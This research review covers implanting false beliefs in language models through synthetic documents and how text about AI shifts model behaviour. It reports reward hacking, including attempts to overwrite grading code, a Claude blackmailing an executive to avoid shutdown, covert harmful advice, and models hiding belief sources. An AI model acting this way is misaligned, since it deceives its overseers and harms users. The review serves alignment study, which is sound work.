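Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility. The last column of the table shows the results from the stricter of their two truth probes.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | Beliefs under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Mostly held | Missed all of them |
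| Events before it ends | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected them |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned | Detected them |

Models trained on the documents applied the claims to questions several steps removed from the original subject. For example, a false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Although all the documents were in English, models endorsed the claims just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Commercial chatbots, by contrast, often describe China differently in Chinese and English.

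Kansas voters in fact rejected the amendment, with 59% voting against it. When a second model argued that such a narrow victory could not have changed the law so quickly, the trained model replied with details from its documents, such as high turnout in conservative rural counties.

More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues gave a trained reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning and told it to look for contradictions. It changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. They caution that developers may not have trained current models to question their own beliefs, so future models could do better.

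The claims about basic science were more fragile. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The stricter probe's failures are notable because the researchers tried to make it hard to fool. They trained it on 20 implanted truths as well as 20 implanted falsehoods, so it could not simply detect recent or machine-written material. But the claims about events after the original training data ended are weaker evidence, because the model had never learned what really happened and often found the false version more likely even before the researchers implanted it. The three undetected claims about earlier events are stronger evidence, since the original training data contradicted them. This test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a linear probe could miss a more complicated difference.

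### Asserting a claim only in the prompt

Prompted models also used the claims, but readily dropped them. When told that it had just been trained on something false, a prompted model answered that Kansans had defeated the amendment, while the model trained on documents still answered that it had passed.

Slocum and colleagues also took a model that had not been trained on the synthetic documents and told it to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on simple questions about the claim but poorly when told to scrutinise its answers. The trained models did better under this scrutiny, so they were probably not pretending in the same way.

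In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt described the facts as false and instructed the model to treat them as true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer endorsed the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training affected a character the model was playing and left the model's ordinary beliefs unchanged. That explanation would fit the results for the finetuned Darwin.

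A warning label had much less effect. The researchers added a notice to the top of each training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. Even a longer notice that identified the false parts weakened only the egregious beliefs. The model could identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked, but it still learned from them. Labelling state media in a corpus might therefore do little to stop a model from believing the plausible claims that state media makes, though a consistent label across millions of documents could have more effect than a notice on one narrow set.

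### Mentioning a claim and believing it

Models trained without the tag and the ordinary web pages kept bringing up the implanted subject. One false claim was that an advisory committee had unanimously recommended Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model trained on this claim might mention Relyvrio when asked about careers in healthcare policy. The researchers counted any mention of the subject, even if the model said nothing false about it.

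This seems to happen because the training is so narrow. If nearly every document is about Relyvrio, a model predicts the documents better by making Relyvrio more likely in every context. The researchers also found signs of this in the models' activations. In a small Qwen model, they measured how training had changed the average activations on unrelated web text. When they pushed the activations further in the same direction, the model wrote text resembling the training documents.

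Mixing in ordinary pages reduced the mentions, because the model then had to predict text about other things. Putting the tag before every synthetic document reduced them further, because the model could learn to mention the subject only after the tag. The researchers didn't train the model to predict the tag itself, so training didn't teach it to produce the tag on its own.

Together, these changes greatly reduced unprompted mentions without much effect on belief. How often a model mentions a claim unprompted is therefore a poor guide to how firmly it believes the claim. A chatbot that rarely mentions a government's achievements could still rely on false claims about them when a user asks for a forecast.

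Mentions and belief were not completely independent. The final models still mentioned their implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did. Cutting the number of documents from 40,000 to 8,000 also reduced mentions, but it weakened belief too. The experiment mainly shows that researchers can reduce mentions while preserving belief, and does not show that a model can learn to mention a claim constantly without coming to believe it.

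How often models mentioned an implanted claim did not depend on whether they treated it as true, either. The researchers told some models that they had recently been trained on false information, told others that the information was true, and asked what it was. Both groups named the implanted subject about equally often, which suggests that they were reporting whatever came up most easily. Asking about "surprising beliefs" also led models to name the subject often, probably because the documents often described the claims as surprising.

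### What makes a claim take hold

To find out which features of the documents matter, Slocum and colleagues started with documents that were vague, contradicted the description of the false world and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then improved one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent and having them state the claim more directly helped a great deal, while making them more realistic mattered much less.

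The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made no clear difference. Models learned the claims about equally well whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

Varying the documents helped models reason from the false claim more than it helped them state it. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but were much less likely to use the claim in indirect tasks.

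Models usually began to favour a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and implausible claims needed more. The best predictor of success was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer. This explained close to 60% of the variation between claims on most tests, and it predicted success much better than the model's own rating of the claim's plausibility.

Other research gives credibility a larger role. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a model on definitions of these aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings. The training data also contained questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always agreed with definitions that began with one string and always contradicted those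 that began with the other.

The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, with no questions to show which were right. It learned more from the definitions that began with the reliable string. The effect was small on ordinary questions. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size. But on one direct test, the model learned even more from definitions that began with a string it had never seen than from those with the reliable string. It may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one.

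The two results are compatible because Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model a way to check each source, while Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed with one another. A model might therefore learn to discount a state news agency if its corpus contains plenty of text that contradicts the agency. It would have little to check the agency against if the agency were almost the only source.

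Frequency can also mislead a model without any source making a false claim. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted how often pairs of words appeared in the same document in the Pile, then tested models trained on it. When asked who owns Bell Labs, GPT-J 6B ranked Google above the correct answer, Nokia. Google appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents and Nokia in 1,744, but a document can mention Google and Bell Labs without claiming that Google owns Bell Labs.

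In 38% of its mistakes, GPT-J chose a word that appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. The share rose to 95% when the right answer was among the rarest. Part of the rise is automatic, because almost any wrong answer is more common than a very rare right one. The study is correlational and covers older models. However, Kang and Choi found a similar relationship between frequency and accuracy in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

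*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, by Zhang, Li and Wu, argues that models trained on a few statements of a new fact tend to learn which words go together instead of the fact itself. Such word associations are a poor basis for reasoning, which could explain why paraphrases taught Slocum and colleagues' models to answer direct questions but helped less with indirect ones.

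### Training a model to believe its prompt

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. Each training example contained a false claim between the markers, followed by a document written as if the claim were true. They then tested the model, usually Qwen3-8B, on claims that were not in its training examples.

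An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the claim and never cited the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. Its answers sometimes relied on a false claim, but they nearly always cited the prompt as the source. The rate was 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000, a rise of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of claims.

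One prompt included the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the trained model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this founding date, and answered 28 years, using 2023 as the current year.

These beliefs were shallower than those from training on a single claim, and the model gave them up more often under pressure. The result was also much weaker in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. It relied on the claims in about 90% of answers but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%, so it seemed to be following an instruction most of the time.

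Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the models for using the claims without citing the prompt. This improved the models' scores, but the researchers acknowledge that the rewards could have taught the models to hide the source without changing what they believed.

### Words of falsity inside the model

To get evidence that did not depend on what the model wrote, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a tool for reading a model's intermediate activations as words. A language model turns its final activations into a score for every possible next token. The lens estimates how activations at an earlier layer affect the final ones, and uses this to translate them:

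word scores at layer l = U(J_l × h_l)

Here h_l is the list of activations at layer l, J_l is the estimated effect of that layer on the final one, and U is the model's own step that turns final activations into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words indicate what the model is disposed to say, including words it never writes.

The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after each model has read a claim. They used 1,025 claims to train one of the models to believe its prompt.

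| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe its prompt | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe its prompt | True | 0.010 |

When the original model accepts a false claim from its prompt, it typically still has an internal signal that the claim is false. Training on documents about one claim removed this signal for that claim but left most of it in place for others. Training the model to believe its prompt removed the signal even for claims that were not in its training data.

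The last result might arise because the model comes to believe each claim as it reads it, or because it has learned to stop checking anything between the markers. Some evidence favours the second explanation. On a standard set of plainly false statements, the trained models' count was about 0.3 without the markers and close to zero with them.

The link with behaviour is also mixed. The trained model kept asserting false claims after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. But within the trained model, the falsity count did not predict which claims the model would keep asserting until after the extra training with rewards.

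### Why probes disagree about prompted claims

The lens suggests that a model can go along with a prompt while representing the prompt's claims as false. Truth probes give conflicting results on this. Slocum and colleagues' standard probe classified most prompted falsehoods as true and the corresponding facts as false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that a historical figure's false beliefs still looked false when the model was prompted to play that figure. Both studies used Llama 3.3 70B.

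The placement of the statements is an unlikely explanation. Slocum and colleagues put them in the model's answers, while Sturgeon and colleagues put them in the user's message. Little changed when Sturgeon and colleagues rescored their results using Slocum and colleagues' method.

The content of the prompts probably matters more. Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for a particular claim, but the Darwin prompt described a person and never mentioned the aether. Asserting a claim gives the model evidence for it, whereas assigning a role mainly tells the model how to speak. Smith and colleagues noticed a similar difference between telling Gemini that it was Qwen and telling it to pretend to be Qwen.

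The difference in claims is another possible explanation. Many of the historical errors contradict basic science, and prompting was also less effective at making Slocum and colleagues' most egregious claims look true. Researchers could test both explanations by applying the same probe to the claim that the aether exists, after a prompt that argues for the aether and after one that only describes Darwin.

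The probe that Slocum and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions may also have tracked the expected answer instead of the truth, as one of Jayabahu's probes did. If a prompt says that cakes bake at 450°F, the expected answer becomes 450°F whatever the model believes. When the researchers used conversations instead of multiple-choice questions, the probe rated prompted claims as less true, though it was also less reliable. Telling the model that it had been trained on falsehoods also lowered the probe's ratings more for prompted claims than for claims learned from documents. Prompted models readily abandon their claims, so the probe probably overstates how much they believe them.

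### How this differs from ordinary pretraining

Synthetic document finetuning is far more concentrated than ordinary pretraining. Half of the training documents concern one claim, and none of those contradict it, whereas state media text in a web corpus covers thousands of subjects and appears alongside text that contradicts it. The synthetic documents probably also have more influence because they are added late in training, as with the scripted news added to Llama 2.

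Such concentrated training can make a model more credulous in general. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including an invented mineral, orrenite, and an invented river, the Ondari. On average, the original Qwen model gave the invented things a 0.8% probability of being real, while models trained on 10,000 documents about one unrelated false claim gave them 34%. The trained models' confidence in real things did not fall. Some of what looks like belief in an implanted claim may therefore be a wider readiness to accept confident text.

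Documents written to implant a claim also describe its consequences, including budgets, safety rules and research findings consistent with it. Coordinated news often repeats the same wording, so hundreds of websites reprinting one government script are closer to the paraphrases in Slocum and colleagues' experiment. A model trained on such reprints might call a government programme a success when asked, but not use that claim when forecasting the programme's budget. It would be more likely to use the claim in its forecast if it had also been trained on speeches, textbooks and economic reports that described the success as established fact.

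## Stories and documents about AI that change how AI behaves

Training corpora include text about AI systems, such as novels in which computers turn on their crews, news reports about chatbots that lie, and research papers on how an AI might escape human control. A model that learns from such text that AI systems deceive people has learned a claim about systems like itself, which could change how it acts as well as what it says.

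When a model applies information from its training that isn't in the prompt, researchers call it out-of-context reasoning. The models that applied a false law of gravity to questions about distant planets did this. When the information is about AI, the model also has to connect it to its own next action.

### Documents that describe cheating without showing it

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published an early demonstration, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well on some measure of success while defeating the purpose of the task. The researchers generated two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One set described Claude as driven to maximise reward and prone to hacking, and the other described it as following the user's intent and never hacking. Both sets discussed reward hacking in similar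 vocabulary, and neither contained an example of it.

The researchers continued pretraining several base models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that included an incentive to cheat. One task was to write a persuasive technical review of a phone. An AI judge counted the review as a hack if, for example, it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems.

In the largest model, the documents about a reward-hacking Claude raised the rate of hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while the opposite documents lowered it to 3.5%. In a model from Anthropic's Haiku series, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2% and the second lowered it to 2.9%. But one model in the experiment did not hack more after the first set, and another did not hack less after the second. Some of the judge's criteria were vague, such as whether a description used pretentious language, so the judge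 could count an honest answer as a hack.

The models could write private notes before answering. In the largest model, the share of responses with notes about maximising reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on the documents about a reward-hacking Claude. It also rose, to 2.2%, after training on the opposite documents, some of which argued that following the user's intent is the best way to get reward. The model wrote about reward more often after both sets but hacked more after only one, so writing about reward does not by itself explain the extra hacking.

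The smallest model came closer to pure repetition. After training on the documents about a well-behaved Claude, it often seemed to be reasoning about reward, but Hu and colleagues read the transcripts and found that it was reciting facts from the documents instead of thinking about its task. Counting reward-related notes would have made the model seem to act on what it had learned.

Realistic post-training removed most of the effect. Before post-training, the Haiku model trained on the reward-hacking documents tried to overwrite the code that graded its programs in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary model. Post-training nearly eliminated both these attempts and the increase in deception. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some may have been noise.

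But post-training may hide an influence without removing it. In another experiment, the researchers first trained models to be helpful. After this training, the models reasoned very little about reward. The researchers then rewarded them for hacking in a toy environment, and the models that had trained on the reward-hacking documents reasoned about reward much more than the others.

### Adding good and bad AIs to a corpus

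Hu and colleagues trained existing models on a large amount of additional text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They were testing for self-fulfilling misalignment, in which training a model on descriptions of AI systems that act against human intentions makes it more likely to act that way itself.

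The researchers trained one model on an ordinary web corpus. For a second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or portrayed other non-human minds unfavourably, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with repeats of the remaining text. They trained two more models on the ordinary corpus plus machine-written documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

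The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the official specification or secretly follow the model's own values. Some questions were based on articles and others on a textbook. The added documents covered scenarios like those in the article-based questions, with about 2,800 documents per question, but none covered the textbook-based questions.

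| Text about AI in the corpus | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. Documents about aligned AIs cut misaligned choices as sharply on the textbook questions, which the documents did not cover, as on the article questions. Documents about misaligned AIs made no difference on the textbook questions, and their effect on the article questions, a move from 45% to 51%, is hard to interpret. Guessing would score 50%, so the change could partly mean that the model became less sure of its answers.

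Filtering out text about AI reduced misaligned choices, but the filter removed neutral and favourable text as well as unfavourable text. Tice and colleagues did not train a model with only the unfavourable portrayals removed, so it is unclear whether those portrayals caused the misaligned choices.

All four models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, and the model trained with added documents about aligned AIs did so on 9%. The model trained with added documents about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

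When the researchers added the documents about aligned AIs only in the last 10% or so of pretraining, they got most of the benefit with about a tenth as much added text. Adding them in the final 1% gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. Documents about misaligned AIs also had a larger effect on base models when they were added late, and in some of these versions the increase in misalignment persisted after post-training.

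These results come from one training run per model, and they measure which of two answers a model picks. Tice and colleagues say their models are too weak for realistic tests in which an AI uses tools and acts over many steps.

### Documents and stories about a better Claude

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used more capable models and a test closer to real conduct. In one of their fictional scenarios, Claude works as an agent with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers recorded how often Claude tried to blackmail him.

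Anthropic had found this behaviour in its Claude 4 models. Kutasov and colleagues think those models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do. The models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which gave little guidance on how to act as an agent. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude.

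To change these expectations, the researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs that live up to it. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail and many were about difficult but ordinary conversations. The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model less harmful.

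Giving reasons for good behaviour seemed to matter more than showing examples of it. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined a very similar temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included more reasoning about the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Conversations in which Claude advised users facing dilemmas worked equally well with far less text, even though Claude itself faced no temptation.

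The researchers also checked whether their models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the content. But training on more documents would probably improve all three measures even if recall had no influence on conduct.

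Another result suggests that the models had not fully applied the constitution to themselves. They gave different answers when asked "what do you think" and "what does Claude think", and the gap remained in the finished model Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn a claim about Claude without treating it as a claim about itself.

### A claim about oneself or a pattern of conduct

Text about AI could change a model's behaviour in two ways. The model might learn a claim about itself, such as "Claude maximises reward", and act on it, in which case it could be said to believe the claim. Or it might pick up a pattern of behaviour without learning any claim it could be said to believe, much as people pick up a friend's turns of phrase.

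*Story Imprinting* (2026) is the best evidence for the second. The researchers trained models on short third-person stories about human characters, which give no direct evidence about what an AI assistant is. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which a helper advises someone. In 100 of them, the other person insults the helper, who then stays friendly but slips in harmful advice.

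After training, the chatbot gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. One trained model first gave safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after a rude message.

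Some traits transferred even though no character stated them. The researchers wrote stories in which a helper gives good advice on spreadsheets while the narration hints at pleasure or reluctance through details such as fingers pausing over the keyboard. They had Kimi K2.6 choose between a spreadsheet task and one that involved comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories about helpers who seemed to like spreadsheets, 16% after stories about those who seemed to dislike them, and 43% after neutral stories.

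The chatbot copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones. In another set of stories, when told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The trained chatbot showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%, averaged over versions that swapped the two habits. When a system prompt made the chatbot dismissive, it copied the dismissive characters more.

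These results are hard to explain with the persona selection model, which treats training examples as evidence about who the Assistant is. A story about a human helper who mentions bees provides little such evidence, and hardly any character in the pretraining corpus would have that habit. *Story Imprinting* proposes that the network's internal state just before the helper mentions bees resembles its state at a similar point in a chat, so it mentions bees there too. The two states are more alike when the character is more like the assistant.

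*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this kind of overlap. The researchers had base versions of OLMo 3 continue text about a person called Alex, described as either malicious or harmless, and took the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. Pushing the finished chat model's activations in that direction made its answers more malicious. The direction had formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, long before the model was trained to act as an assistant. The experiment shows that the model uses some of the same internal machinery to represent a described person's traits and the assistant's, but it doesn't show that stories change the assistant through that machinery.

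Resemblance could also affect whose opinions a model picks up. In another set of stories, characters argued about whether to prioritise future generations or people alive today, and details such as a branded cup linked each character to an elite or less selective university. When the elite characters favoured future generations, GPT-4.1 did so in 54.8% of its free-form answers, compared with 27.5% when the universities were assigned at random. Slocum and colleagues found no clear effect of credible sources on factual claims, so prestige alone may not explain this result.

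Most of these experiments trained the model to produce the stories as replies to a user's request. A base model trained directly on the stories also favoured characters like the persona it was playing, but much less strongly when the stories were diluted with ordinary pretraining text. Ordinary fiction in a web corpus could therefore have a small effect.

The reward-hacking experiment by Hu and colleagues fits better with models learning a claim about themselves than with models copying behaviour. Its documents named Claude and contained no demonstrations, and the models reasoned about reward before acting. The effect of Claude's name in the blackmail research also suggests that a model's behaviour depends on who it takes itself to be, although Claude's safety training as a whole could have produced this effect. The documents about aligned AIs in *Alignment Pretraining* fit both explanations,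 because they both described how AIs behave and showed the behaviour.

*Story Imprinting* reports a preliminary finding that AI characters influenced the assistant no more than human characters did. This suggests that the model absorbed patterns from the stories rather than reasoning "AIs do this, and I am an AI", because that reasoning should have made stories about AIs more influential.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about Ducky, an invented character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The documents alone had almost no visible effect. But after further training to explain science in Ducky's style, the models also began urging users to let their friendships drift. Across three such characters and two models, the trait left out of the further training appeared in 23% to 93% of relevant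 answers, and it never appeared without the documents. The models may have inferred that they were Ducky, or learning the style may have triggered a pattern linked to it.

An experimenter could test the two explanations by describing the same conduct in every document and changing only who does it. One set of documents would say that Claude hacks its rewards, another that a rival company's model does, and a third that a human adviser with Claude's manner does. If Claude acts on a claim about itself, only the first set should change its behavior much. If it absorbs patterns, all three sets should change its behavior, and documents about the human adviser might have more effect than documents about an AI that behaves quite unlike Claude.

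The experimenter could then add documents explaining that the reports about Claude were mistaken and were about another model. If the model hacks because of a belief about itself, it should hack less once it accepts the correction, while an absorbed habit would probably persist. Asking the model whether it hacks would be less useful, because a model might accurately report a habit that its beliefs about itself didn't cause.

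### Endorsing a rule without following it

A model's stated principles can also be a poor guide to how it behaves. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who follow an invented charter, even when this costs more. They then trained it on 8,192 dispatching examples in which the choice that followed the charter was always the cheapest. When the charter later conflicted with the cheapest option, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

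Changing 164 of those examples to favour profit cut this to 13%. Yet in conversation, the two versions of the model recited the charter and claimed to prefer its rules about equally often. The effect of documents in favour of profit was also easy to weaken. When 2% of the examples conflicted with them, profitable choices fell from 92% to 46%. The documents determined the model's behaviour only when the examples didn't show whether to favour profit.

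In a related experiment, the researchers trained another model with reinforcement learning instead of example answers. The model's written reasoning sometimes quoted the charter before choosing the profitable option anyway, so it had clearly not forgotten the charter. It may have learned that this task called for profit regardless of its stated principles. In that case, it would know and endorse the charter without acting on it.

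The documents also gave limited help with rules that the later examples never covered. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them. Hu and colleagues had shown that description alone can change behaviour, but showing someone following the rules seems to add a good deal.

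In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar gap using tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model then defended this view in arguments, applied it to related tasks and approved more of its own hacks.

They next rewarded the model for hacking on coding problems. This kind of training can cause emergent misalignment, but telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable largely prevents it. If the model had believed the documents, they should have had a similar effect. Instead, it became more misaligned than models without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, while those models scored 0.25 to 0.36.

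The documents did have some influence. When a different set linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that learned to hack also took on those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They suspect their documents even strengthened that link. One began with the story of a boat-racing AI that drove in circles to collect points, which people usually tell as a warning.

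Their experiment adds a demanding test of how deeply a model believes a claim, by checking whether the claim changes what the model learns from later training. A model could pass the usual questions and debates and still fail this test. Researchers could also apply it to political slant, because a model that defends a government's record might still learn from new reports as if the record were poor.

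Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of Anthropic's current research, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement covers more than training on documents and stories. It is compatible with the large drop in blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues report, because their later training supported the constitution or was neutral towards it. The charter, by contrast, lost its influence on behaviour when a few later examples rewarded the opposite.
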